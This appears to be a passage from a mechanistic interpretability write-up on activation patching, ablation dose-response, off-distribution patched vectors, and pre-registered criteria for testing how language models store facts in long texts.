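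An apparent backup may also have been active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict, and many other components counteracted them even in the unmodified model. Weakening the main neurons also weakened this counteraction, which looks like repair if a researcher compares only the unmodified model with one that lacks the neurons.

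Ahmad and colleagues told the two apart by changing the main neurons gradually. The same approach would work for the activations at the test position:

n(k) = n_full + k · (n_neutral − n_full), for k = 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1

A backup that switches on only when the fact is missing should do nothing at first and then respond suddenly, while a component that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion to k. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions and found a reliable proportional response in 68 of them.

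### Vectors that no text would produce

Patching can also create combinations of activations that the model would never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose all natural vectors lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, and two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first entry of (r, 0) with the second entry of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because its distance from the origin is √2 · r.

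Grant and colleagues call such a vector harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers, and harmful if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, because the intervention can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Swapping n alone carries this risk, since it combines activations from one text with a residual vector from another. Swapping whole positions carries it too, because it can put individually natural vectors into an unnatural combination.

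Checking whether a patched vector looks unusual isn't enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models hidden pathways that were inactive on all normal test prompts. They then asked which of the interventions that gave the expected answer had worked through a hidden pathway. On a pronoun task, the distance between the patched vector and its nearest natural neighbour predicted this worse than random guessing.

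A test on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron to stay within its normal range for the model's answer, and measured how much of the answer remained. This detected most of the successes that came through hidden pathways when those pathways pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. It was much less reliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual, which is the more worrying case for the packing texts.

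In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method that searches for an effective intervention while avoiding the most obvious directions. Swaps between two real texts are probably safer because they involve no such search.

A control swap would show whether the procedure itself disturbs the model. The researchers replace the vector at the test position with the one from another text in which the same person packed the lamp, so the answer should stay the same. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies a similar principle to a vision model by comparing the removal of a block with changes of the same size unrelated to what the block computed.

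### Results that would refute each account

The researchers should set their criteria before they see the data. A suitable threshold is 60% accuracy on new texts, at a distance of 2,048 tokens and with 16 facts.

The whole-prefix account, as a claim about what a probe can decode, would be wrong if accuracy at the test position were reliably below 60% while the same kind of probe could read nearly all the facts at the packing sentences. The probe would also have to fail on n in every layer, as would a small nonlinear probe. Failure on n alone would refute the account for the MLP activations but leave it open for the residual stream. This experiment could not refute the claim that the prefix is identifiable, since a very faint trace of each fact would be enough to identify it.

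To refute the local-storage account, the probe would have to read facts reliably at the test token before the question appears, and the model would have to answer correctly when only the test position came from the full text. Without the second result, the facts might be a by-product that the model never uses, which is compatible with local storage. If the account fails only for facts on the list, it could still be right about any fact that the model has no basis for predicting a question about.

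The selective-summary account is harder to refute, because a supporter can always say that the model stored more or less than expected. The account needs a definite prediction, such as accuracy at least 10 percentage points higher for facts on the list and a total that grows by less than half when N rises from 16 to 64. It would fail if the probe read all 64 facts equally well, on the list or not, or if it read none of them.

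Even then, a supporter could reply that pretrained models have learned to retain names in general, and that the instruction has little effect on them. The two small models test this reply. If the model that never gets questions about half of the objects retains those objects as well as the other model does, relevance during training doesn't determine what a position keeps either.
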